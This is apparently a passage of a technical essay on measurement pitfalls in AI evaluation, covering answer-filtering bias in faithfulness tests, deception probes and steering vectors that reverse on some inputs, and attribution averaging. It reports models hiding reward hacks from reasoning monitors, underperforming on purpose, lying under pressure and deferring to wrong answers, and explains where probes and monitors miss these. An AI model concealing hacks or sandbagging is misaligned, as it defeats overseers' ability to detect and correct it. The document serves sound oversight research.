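A and C can be correlated because something else affects both. In the example with models A and B, hard questions lower both accuracy and faithfulness. Keeping only correct answers therefore keeps mostly easy questions, which raises average faithfulness. An evaluator who can measure difficulty can remove this part of the gap by comparing the models separately at each difficulty level.

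Selection on a common effect, or collider bias, works differently. Suppose all questions are equally hard, and a model can get one right either by reasoning through it or by remembering the answer from its training data. It reasons on half of the questions and remembers half of the answers, independently:

| | Remembers the answer | Does not remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 25%, correct | 25%, correct |
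| Does not reason | 25%, correct | 25%, wrong |

The filter removes only the bottom right cell. The model reasons on 50% of all questions but on two thirds of those it got right, a gap of 16.7 points. The filter also creates a correlation between remembering an answer and reasoning. Among correct answers, the model reasoned on half of the questions whose answers it remembered and on all of the others. A researcher who saw only these might conclude that memorisation makes the model reason less. Separating the questions by difficulty would not help, because they are all equally difficult.

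#### What the arithmetic problems showed

To estimate the role of difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by their number of editable steps, from 1 to 11. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals with one editable step and complied on 92% of the edited versions. With seven steps, the figures were 42% and 32%. Using the law of total covariance, Pan and Pan divided the 7.4-point gap into 3.1 points between these groups and 4.2 points within them. The part between groups is 42.8% of the gap, with an interval of 27% to 69%.

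This figure does not measure how much of the gap difficulty caused. The number of steps is a crude measure of difficulty, since compliance was higher with 11 steps (55%) than with three, five, seven or eight. Grouping the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer gave a share of 26.6%. The part of the gap within groups could come from finer differences in difficulty, from collider bias or from something else, and Pan and Pan don't explain it.

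The main runs showed no direct evidence of collider bias. Problems arose when a stated value was usually the correct answer and a model could copy it as a shortcut. Software that searched the responses for copying found none, but it could not detect a model that copied a correct value without mentioning it.

A small additional test shows how much a filter could hide if models did take such shortcuts. When Pan and Pan told DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rely on a "definitive" value that was in fact wrong, it did so on all 12 problems they could score. Every answer was wrong, so an evaluator who kept only correct answers would have seen none of this behaviour. In another test, with prompts that pushed models towards the stated value, GLM-5.3 copied it on five of 50 problems. The value was correct in all five, so these cases would have passed the filter.

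### When filtering changes a ranking

By Bayes' theorem, filtering multiplies the odds of compliance by a factor L:

odds among correct answers = odds among all answers × L, where L = P(C = 1 | A = 1)/P(C = 1 | A = 0)

L is how many times more likely the model is to have solved the original when it complies than when it does not. For GLM-5.3, L is 0.590/0.438, or 1.35. Suppose model B complies more often than model A over all inputs. Filtering puts A ahead exactly when

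L of A / L of B > odds of B / odds of A

Pan and Pan derive this condition for a simplified case, in which a model complies if and only if it relies on its written reasoning. In their example, A relies on its reasoning 45% of the time and B 70%. After filtering, the figures are 50.4% for A and 30.8% for B.

This calculated example needs extreme assumptions. Model A has a shortcut available on 90% of problems and B on 1%, and reasoning without a shortcut leads to a correct answer only 0.1% of the time. Pan and Pan tried 39,999 versions of model A against the same model B, and 40.6% of them produced a reversal. When they raised the success rate of reasoning without a shortcut from 0.1% to 5%, only 3.6% did, and at 10% only three versions did. Shortcuts are therefore an unlikely reason for a reversal between competent models. Differences in accuracy on hard questions, as in the example at the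 start of this section, seem a more realistic reason.

The simplified case also fits real models poorly. It predicted gaps 6 to 12 times as large as those Pan and Pan observed:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Complied, all | Complied, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
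| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first over all problems and third after filtering, but the top three filtered rates are within a point of each other, far too close to establish an order. The filter did visibly hide a possible difference, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead of almost 5 points over GLM-5.3 disappeared. For two of the four models, the gap itself could be zero.

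### Filters in published tests

Pan and Pan also examined which inputs 18 papers on written reasoning and related topics included in their results. According to this review, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for shortcuts only in Putnam competition solutions with correct answers, and Bogdan and colleagues used only correct answers in one of two analyses of which reasoning steps matter. Tutek and colleagues kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. Chen and colleagues kept only cases in which adding a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one.

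The review was not a systematic sample, so it does not show how common any of these filters is. The two analyses of correct answers measured different properties than Pan and Pan's test did, and a 7.4-point gap on arithmetic problems is weak evidence of how much the analyses' results would change.

The hint test measures whether a model mentions a hint that influenced it, so it makes sense to exclude questions where the hint had no influence and the model has nothing to disclose. Averaging over all questions would mix how often the model discloses a hint's influence with how often hints influence it.

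But comparing disclosure rates alone can mislead. Suppose hints change model A's answer on 10% of questions, and it fails to mention the hint in 60% of those cases. For model B, the figures are 40% and 30%. B discloses hints more reliably when they change its answer, but a user would get an answer changed by an undisclosed hint on 12% of questions with B (0.4 × 0.3) and only 6% with A (0.1 × 0.6). Calculating these overall rates requires both the filtered rate and the share of questions that pass the filter.

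### Silent shortcuts in a Google training run

The inputs that pass a filter can also change while a developer trains a single model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training process put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was a chance to see what this does to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results, which are easy to confuse because they measure different things:

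| Measure | Change during training | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terminology | Fell by 61% (relative) | How often such words appeared |
| Solution characteristics linked to hacking | Rose by 26% (relative) | Features of the solutions, whatever the reasoning mentioned |
| Silent hacks | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention |

Only the last measure is a share of reward hacks. The figures do not support reading the 61% as a fall in openly discussed hacks. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative fall of 28%. For the number of openly discussed hacks to have fallen by 61%, the total number of hacks would have had to fall by about 46%, but the characteristics of the solutions suggest that hacking became more common. The model may have used fewer of these words each time it mentioned a hack.

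If hacking rose by 26%, as the characteristics linked to it did, then openly discussed hacks became about 10% less common and silent hacks became about four times as common. This is a rough estimate, because a solution can have those characteristics without being a hack.

A developer who looked for hacks by searching the model's reasoning would have missed about one in nine at the start of training and more than one in three by the end, yet would have seen what looked like a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about equally often throughout. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacks less often in the first run.

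### Reporting both averages

Filtering can be the right choice even when a score over all inputs exists. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) studied whether a model changes its answer when told that someone else chose a different one. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions, first on their own and then with added sentences such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was always wrong. The raw rate is how often the model chose X. The filtered rate covers only questions the model had answered correctly without the sentence, because a model that would have chosen X anyway has not been influenced. Both rates exclude replies without a valid answer, including refusals.

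| Model | Correct without the sentence | Chose X, raw | Chose X, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0% | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 21.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.4% | 33.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2% | 47.0% | 27.5% |

Claude and GPT-5.4 have almost the same raw rate, but Claude's filtered rate is 4 points higher. The filtered rate is the right measure of how often a model gives up a correct answer, but it ignores more than half of the questions for both models. GPT-5.4's figures imply that it chose X on about 31% of the questions it had first got wrong. On some of those it would have chosen X anyway, but on others it may have switched from one wrong answer to another because of the sentence. An evaluator could include these switches by counting every change to X from a different answer, as a share of all questions.

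Invalid replies made up 11% of Claude's responses and almost none of GPT-5.4's. Counting them as not choosing X would lower Claude's raw rate from 20.8% to 18.5%.

The filter affects comparisons between sentences much less than comparisons between models. Whether a question passes depends on the model's answer before any sentence was shown, so each model is scored on nearly the same questions in every version. Attributing X to an expert gave a filtered rate of 41.1%, while attributing it to a majority of people gave 12.5%, a difference of 28.6 percentage points. The raw rates were 52.4% and 25.6%, a difference of 26.8 points.

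Pan and Pan recommend averaging over all inputs when the property can be measured on every one, and reporting the filtered average beside the full one when both are available. They acknowledge a weakness in the full average. When a model gets the original problem wrong and the edited one right, it may have reasoned faithfully and made a slip, or the agreement may be a coincidence. Reporting the four counts, as in the table for GLM-5.3, lets readers calculate both averages and decide how to treat these cases.

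For most tests in ordinary language, no program can compute the right answer after an edit, so it may be impossible to compute a full average. An evaluator can still report what share of inputs passed the filter, which limits what the full average could be. Suppose Pan and Pan had known only that GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of the problems and complied on 58.1% of those. Its compliance over all problems could then have been anywhere from 29.9%, if it never complied on the others, to 78.4%, if it always did.

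## Probes and steering vectors: one direction, opposite results

A model's written reasoning can omit misbehaviour, as it did in Google's training run, so researchers also work directly with the model's activations. They use probes to read properties from the activations, and steering vectors to change the activations and push the model's behaviour one way. Each tool relies on a single direction in the activations, and the same direction can work as intended on some inputs and in reverse on others.

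### Finding the direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a vector h, a list of several thousand numbers. To train a linear probe for deception, a researcher collects responses labelled as honest or deceptive, records h for each one (often averaged over its tokens) and looks for weights w and a constant b that make

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

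as close as possible to the labels. Here w·h is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in w and h. It measures how far the response lies in the direction w, and the probe uses it as a deception score.

A steering vector usually comes from pairs of examples. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave models questions with two possible answers, one that showed a trait (y⁺) and one that did not (y⁻). They recorded the activations at each answer and averaged the differences over N questions:

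v = (1/N) × Σ [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

To strengthen the trait, they added λv to the activations while the model processed a new question. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ should weaken the trait.

The probe is reliable only if a larger w·h means more deception on every kind of input, and steering is reliable only if adding v strengthens the trait on every input. Neither method of finding the direction guarantees this. Training finds the w that fits the labelled examples best overall. The vector v is an average over inputs, so differences that point in opposite directions can cancel when it is computed.

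### A deception probe on ten datasets

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how well one deception probe works on different kinds of deception. They trained it on about 200 simple factual statements. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, processed each statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to tell from the model's activations which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true.

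They then applied the probe to ten datasets of responses that Gemma had written itself, and calculated its AUC on each. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means honest responses tend to score higher than deceptive ones.

The mean AUC was 0.689, but the ten values ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The table shows half of the datasets, along with the results of some more specialised probes.

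| Dataset | General probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose in a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On the dataset about known facts, the honest response had a higher deception score than the deceptive one in about 63% of comparisons. This is unlikely to be chance, because with about 200 responses the standard error of the AUC is roughly 0.04. Reversing the sign of the scores would raise the AUC on this dataset to 0.626 but lower it on the first dataset from 0.984 to 0.016.

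Natarajan and colleagues looked at individual responses to find out what had gone wrong. In one, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The general probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to whether the model departs from its role, as it does when it answers truthfully in a role that calls for lying.

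#### Probes for particular kinds of deception

The specialised probes had the same design but different instructions. The researchers took 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and forgery, from an existing classification and wrote a pair of instructions for each. An instruction to give the more convenient answer even if it is inaccurate produced the best probe for known facts, and instructions about concealment produced the best one for deliberate underperformance.

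The mean of 0.797 overstates what a developer would achieve, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on that dataset. The highest of 16 noisy scores is partly luck, especially on a small dataset. The smallest dataset had 54 responses, so an AUC of around 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.07. When the researchers instead chose a single probe for its average performance on separate responses, it reached a mean of 0.721.

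Two checks suggest that the advantage of specialised probes is not all luck. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each type of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should work. The matching probe beat the general one on 12 of the 16 datasets, but it was among the top three on only eight. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, but a developer can't rely on a probe's name to find the best one.

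### Pooled AUCs and shared thresholds

The figure of 0.689 is a mean of ten AUCs. A single AUC calculated from all the responses together would probably be different, because it would also compare deceptive responses from one dataset with honest responses from another.

Let p_g be the share of all deceptive responses that come from group g, and q_k the share of all honest responses that come from group k. Let A_gk be the chance that a deceptive response from g has a higher score than an honest one from k. Then

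pooled AUC = Σ p_g × q_k × A_gk, summed over all pairs of groups g and k

The terms where g = k are the AUCs of the individual groups. If ten groups have equal size and the same proportion of deceptive responses, these terms make up only a tenth of the total.

Imagine a probe that gives every response one of four scores:

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 6 | 7 |
| Factual answers | 1 | 2 |

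The AUC is 1 for fiction and 1 for factual answers. If the four kinds of response are equally common, the pooled AUC is 0.75, because deceptive factual answers score lower than honest fiction.

The same table shows why one threshold can fail in a group with a high AUC. A system that flags every score above 4 will flag all the fiction and none of the factual answers, so it is right half the time in each group. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 catches every deceptive response but still flags all the honest fiction. The AUC within a group depends only on the order of its scores, so adding 5 to all of them leaves it unchanged. The offset c(x) in reward models causes the same problem with fixed thresholds.

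Natarajan and colleagues saw something like this in practice, when their general probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They argue that matched probes substantially reduce false alarms, and cite the rise in AUC from 0.374 to 0.697 on known facts. AUC alone cannot show this, because the false-alarm rate depends on a threshold and AUC does not use one. Even at 0.697, an honest response scores higher than a dishonest one in about 30% of comparisons.

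A pooled AUC can also be far too high. Suppose the scores in both groups are reversed:

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 7 | 6 |
| Factual answers | 2 | 1 |

The AUC is now 0 in each group. But if 90% of the deceptive responses are fiction and 90% of the honest ones are factual answers, the pooled AUC is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is a Simpson's reversal, and it can happen on a fixed benchmark. An evaluator can easily create it by taking deceptive responses mainly from role-play scenarios and honest ones mainly from ordinary questions, because the probe can then score well by recognising role-play.

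Running several specialised probes together brings back the threshold problem in another form. If ten probes each flag a different 1% of honest responses, a system that acts on any flag will raise false alarms on 10% of honest responses. Lowering that rate requires stricter thresholds, which miss more deception.

### Directions that do not transfer

Researchers ran into this problem before they tried to detect strategic deception. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that these probes misclassified negated versions of statements from the training data.

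A probe trained to detect truth might instead learn which words belong together. It would then give high truth scores to both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". Such a probe could be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that modern truth probes transfer well between some domains and badly between others. They used Llama 3.3 70B and wrote or adapted statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But on two further datasets, these probes had AUCs of around 0.55, little better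 than guessing.

One of these consisted of sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after adding a biography of an expert user who stated an answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own.

In the other dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. This reversal depends partly on the choice of labels. A probe that learned to recognise true statements in this dataset would classify them as lies, so its AUC on ordinary data would be near 0. Better training cannot settle whether a truthful answer from someone told to lie counts as deceptive, because that depends on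 what "deceptive" means.

Sycophantic lies seem to have become harder to detect during the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the ordinary types (all but ethics) had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one.

#### The information is present

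A probe can have a low AUC in a new domain even when the activations contain the relevant information. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and applied it to three other datasets. In two, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and either reports on the trade or answers a direct question about it. In the third, the model deliberately underperforms on a test.

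The probe's AUC was 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the direct questions and 0.606 on underperformance. Probes trained on the new datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. These probes used only 100 principal components of the role-playing data, the directions in which those activations vary most. Those components therefore contained the information needed to classify the new data, but the original probe had learned a direction that did not transfer to the new datasets.

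Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better direction by searching for small sets of components on which a probe trained with role-playing labels would transfer well. They used labelled examples from the new datasets to guide the search. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough. The AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 for reports, almost as high as for a probe trained on reports, and from 0.606 to 0.832 for underperformance. Keeping only the components that the original probe had weighted most heavily did not help, which suggests that the probe relied mostly on features specific to role-play.

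Natarajan and colleagues similarly found that probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets. These high scores are weak evidence that the probes detect deception, because a probe could instead rely on any other difference between the two classes in its dataset.

### Inputs that steer the wrong way

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering vectors on each input, whereas earlier research had mostly reported the average effect. They tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets, most of them about traits such as willingness to accept new goals, preference for immediate rewards, or interest in music. Each question had two options marked A and B, which in many datasets were Yes and No.

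For each question x and multiplier λ, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the trait:

m(x, λ) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. The researchers used seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope is the steerability. Because the seven values of λ add up to zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope for one question is

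s(x) = (1/7) × Σ λ × m(x, λ)

A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that a larger λ makes the model favour the trait less. A dataset's steerability equals the average of its questions' slopes, so it can hide opposite effects just as an average safety score can. If half of the questions have a slope of +3 and the other half −1, the dataset has a steerability of +1, and the vector appears to work.

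Every dataset contained some anti-steerable questions, and in several they made up almost half. In the most steerable datasets, the slopes clustered around a single positive value. In less steerable ones, they more often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. If a vector did almost nothing, noise would make about half of the slopes slightly negative, which would be harmless. A separate cluster well below zero means that the vector has a real effect in the wrong direction on those questions.

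The researchers read the logits directly instead of sampling answers, so random sampling does not explain the negative slopes. But a negative slope does not always mean the model changes its answer. If m falls from 5 to 4, the model still strongly prefers the same option.

#### Answer letters

Part of the variation came from the format of the answers, which is unrelated to the traits. In some datasets, steering worked better when the answer that showed the trait was option A, and in others when it was option B. Steering also tended to work better when that answer was Yes. These two factors explained a large share of the variance between questions in some datasets but little in others.

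Suppose that adding v pushes the model towards the trait by c and towards the letter B by b. The slope is then c + b if B is the answer that shows the trait, and c − b if A is. With c = 0.5 and b = 2, the slopes are +2.5 and −1.5. If A and B each show the trait in half of the questions, the slopes form two clusters and half of the questions are anti-steerable, but the mean slope is still +0.5.

Tan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by assigning the letters at random. About half of the differences in v were therefore A minus B and half were B minus A, so the letters should have cancelled out. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter would not have helped either, because that shifts m by the same amount at every λ and leaves the slope unchanged.

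These findings come from multiple-choice questions. Ordinary conversation has no option B to favour, so some of the anti-steerable inputs may have negative slopes because of the test format. Other incidental features could have the same effect in free text, but the experiments did not test this.

#### The same pattern with other training prompts

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better way of collecting the examples would solve the problem. The researchers calculated steering vectors for 36 datasets in seven ways, such as with instructions to show the trait or with five worked examples. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% in individual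 datasets.

The vectors often differed greatly. The cosine similarity between two vectors from the same dataset but different prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. A shortage of examples does not explain the unreliability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a related master's thesis, found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, and the main experiments used 250.

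### Predicting where steering works

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training examples that predict how well a dataset can be steered. The first is how closely the individual differences h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) align with v, measured by average cosine similarity. The second is how well v separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. When both were high, steering had larger effects and fewer questions were anti-steerable.

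A simple model shows why agreement matters. Let d(x) be the difference for input x, and assume that the effect of adding v on that input is v·d(x). Suppose that d(x) is (1, 2) for 70% of inputs and (1, −2) for 30%. Then

v = 0.7 × (1, 2) + 0.3 × (1, −2) = (1, 0.8)

The effect is 1 + 1.6 = +2.6 on the larger group and 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 on the smaller one. The mean effect is 0.7 × 2.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.64.

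In this model, the mean effect equals v·v, the squared length of the vector, because v is the average of all the d(x). It cannot be negative, however many inputs move the wrong way. This may be why steering vectors so reliably look good on average. Real models do not follow this rule exactly, and the average effect on the six least steerable datasets was slightly negative with some prompts.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

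SNR = |v|² / (total variance of h for y⁺ + total variance of h for y⁻)

The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance. Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations with a known feature direction. In these, the ratio mainly reflected how closely v matched that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is plausible evidence that steering fails when v is a poor estimate of the trait's direction, although they note that they did not test for causation in real models. They also predicted only the average steerability for a whole dataset, so a developer could use the ratio to reject a weak vector but not to identify the inputs on which a good vector has the opposite effect.

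Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, made predictions for individual responses. They generated 1.4 million steered free-text responses using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a range of steering strengths. The concepts included using emojis and writing as a caring friend. Another model classified each response as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt, as under-steering if it did not show the concept, or as over-steering if it no longer made sense. Across the three small models they tested, only 11% to 23% of responses were successes, partly because many of the strengths were too weak or too strong.

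Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the activations at the first six tokens of a response. They scored it by macro-F1, which weights the three outcomes equally, penalises both missed cases and false predictions, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For vectors calculated as mean differences, the classifier scored about 0.8 on concepts from its training data and about 0.7 on new ones. It was best at recognising over-steering, and its most common error was mistaking success for under-steering.

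A developer can use such predictions to choose a strength for each prompt. However, the three outcomes do not include reversal, so a response that moves away from the concept counts as under-steering, just like one that does not change. A developer who sees under-steering would naturally increase λ, which would make a reversed effect worse.

#### Directions that detect well and steer in reverse

A vector that separates examples well can still push the model the wrong way. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied vectors for single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These vectors were also mean differences, and the researchers used AUC to measure how well each one detected a concept. In three models, they found vectors with a high AUC that weakened the concept when added and strengthened it when subtracted.

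Reversing the sign of an inverted vector corrects it. To find the inverted vectors, Torop and colleagues added each vector at its own head and checked the scores at later heads that also detected the concept. If those scores fell, they reversed the vector. This improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

Reversing the sign does not solve the problem of anti-steerable inputs, because the other inputs would then move the wrong way. In the example where half of the questions have a slope of +3 and half −1, the slopes would become −3 and +1, and the average would fall from +1 to −1. Torop and colleagues treat inversion as a separate phenomenon that is consistent across inputs, but their definition does not quite establish that, because it uses scores averaged over prompts. A vector could meet the definition even if a minority of inputs responded normally.

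### Several concepts or a spurious feature

There are two main explanations for why one direction has opposite results. A word such as "deception" may cover several concepts that the model represents separately. Alternatively, the direction may capture a spurious feature that occurs with the concept in the training examples but not elsewhere. In the first case, a developer needs several probes or vectors and a way to choose between them. In the second, more varied training examples might be enough to find one good direction.

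If two concepts have unrelated directions, a probe for one should do no better than chance on the other, with an AUC near 0.5. An AUC reliably below 0.5 means that the direction carries something whose relation to the label changes sign. The results for deliberate underperformance (0.518) and sycophantic lies (about 0.55) fit unrelated concepts, but the result for known facts (0.374) does not. A spurious feature could explain that result, and so could a conflict between the two concepts, as in the Boeing example, where being faithful to the role requires being unfaithful to the facts.

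Changing the suspected feature while keeping the concept fixed is more informative. Swapping the answer letters does this, and where steerability changes with the letter, the cause must be spurious. This is the clearest evidence in the steering experiments. In many datasets, though, the answer letter leaves most of the variance in steerability unexplained, and Tan and colleagues suggest that some traits may correspond to several behaviours in the model.

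For probes, the search by Yoo and Skapars also favours a spurious feature as the explanation. Selecting components allowed a probe trained on role-playing labels to reach an AUC of 0.929 on false trading reports, which should not have been possible if the reports had nothing in common with role-playing lies. The search used labels from the new dataset, which makes this less conclusive. But the researchers also asked a language model to describe each component from examples and judge how widely it would apply, without any data from the new domains. Using only the 19 most highly rated components raised the AUC to 0.881 on the reports, but it reached only 0.662 on underperformance. The experiment covers one model and one source of training data.

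Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all of their domains together, and it did well on every one, including sycophantic lies. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it, but a probe can do well on every domain even if the domains don't share a concept. Suppose a model records truth about facts as +1 or −1 in one coordinate and truth in sycophantic answers as +1 or −1 in another, with the unused coordinate always at 0. A probe with weights (1, 1) would classify both domains perfectly. A probe trained only on facts would have weights (1, 0) and an AUC of 0.5 on the sycophantic answers.

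Ying and colleagues also report that they could predict transfer between domains almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a weighted similarity between the two domains' probes. With their weighting, this similarity is algebraically equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Good transfer is to be expected when a probe scores responses much like a probe trained on them. The calculation confirms that transfer depends on the learned direction, but does not show whether a poor direction reflects a separate concept or a spurious feature.

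Their other experiments are better evidence for several concepts. After they removed the most general truth directions from the activations, they could still train accurate probes for single domains, but these probes performed close to chance on the other domains. Adding a domain's own direction made the model more confident in correct answers, while adding the general direction made it slightly less confident. A direction can therefore help detect falsehood in many domains even if the model doesn't use it to generate text.

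The specialised deception probes seem to measure fewer distinct concepts than their names suggest. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were strongly correlated, at 0.84 or more, so these six seem to measure nearly the same thing. Scores from the probe for counterfeit evidence differed from those of all the others.

Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. Spurious features probably explain much of why probes fail to transfer, and they probably also explain the anti-steerable inputs in datasets where the answer letter matters. Separate concepts better explain why a general truth direction steers worse than specific ones. The cause of the remaining anti-steerable inputs is unknown, and finding it would probably require grouping inputs by the mechanism the model uses on them.

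## Attribution maps and circuits averaged over examples

Grouping inputs by the mechanism a model uses on them requires measuring that mechanism on each input. Attribution methods do this by scoring each input feature or model component on each example. A common way to score a component is to replace its activation with the one it has on a contrasting prompt, where a different answer is correct, and measure how far the model's preference for the original answer falls. The score is positive if the component's original activation raised that preference and negative if it lowered it.

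When researchers average these scores over a dataset, the result depends on how they treat the signs.

### Signed and absolute averages

Suppose component A scores +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half, much as a steering vector does when half the inputs are anti-steerable. The table compares A with three other components.

| Component | First half | Second half | Signed mean | Mean of absolute values | Absolute value of mean |
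|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The signed mean makes A look irrelevant, although no other component has a larger effect on any example. The mean of absolute values ranks A first, but it doesn't distinguish B, which always supports the answer, from C, which always opposes it. The absolute value of the mean loses both A's effect, which cancels before the sign is removed, and the difference in sign between B and C.

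Errors in individual scores also tend to cancel in a signed mean but not in a mean of absolute values. If a component does nothing and its scores contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, its mean absolute score will be about 0.8, however many examples there are.

Reporting both the signed mean and the mean of absolute values reveals cancellation, because the two differ in size only if some scores are positive and others negative. But both means are the same for B and D, even though D does twice as much as B on half of the examples and nothing on the rest, so telling them apart requires the individual scores.

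### Flat curves that hide opposite slopes

Statisticians encountered the same problem when explaining models that predict a number from a short list of features. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the partial dependence curve, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To compute it, one sets that feature to a value v in every row of the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions:

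partial dependence(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, other features of row i)

Repeating this for many values of v gives the curve.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, showed how misleading the curve can be. They generated 1,000 data points from the rule

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each X is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Y falls by 5 for each unit of X₂ when X₃ is negative and rises by 5 when it is not. The average slope is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 5 = 0. The partial dependence curve of a model fitted to these data was almost flat, which suggests that X₂ does not matter.

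They draw the N curves separately instead of averaging them. Each one, called an individual conditional expectation curve, shows the prediction for one row as the chosen feature varies. In the example, some curves rise and others fall, and the partial dependence curve is their average.

The same thing happened with real data on Boston house prices. In a model fitted by Goldstein and colleagues, the average predicted price hardly changed with the age of the homes in a neighbourhood. When they shifted the curves for individual neighbourhoods to start at zero, the curves spread out by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms seemed to explain the spread, since the predicted price rose with age in neighbourhoods with larger homes and fell in the others.

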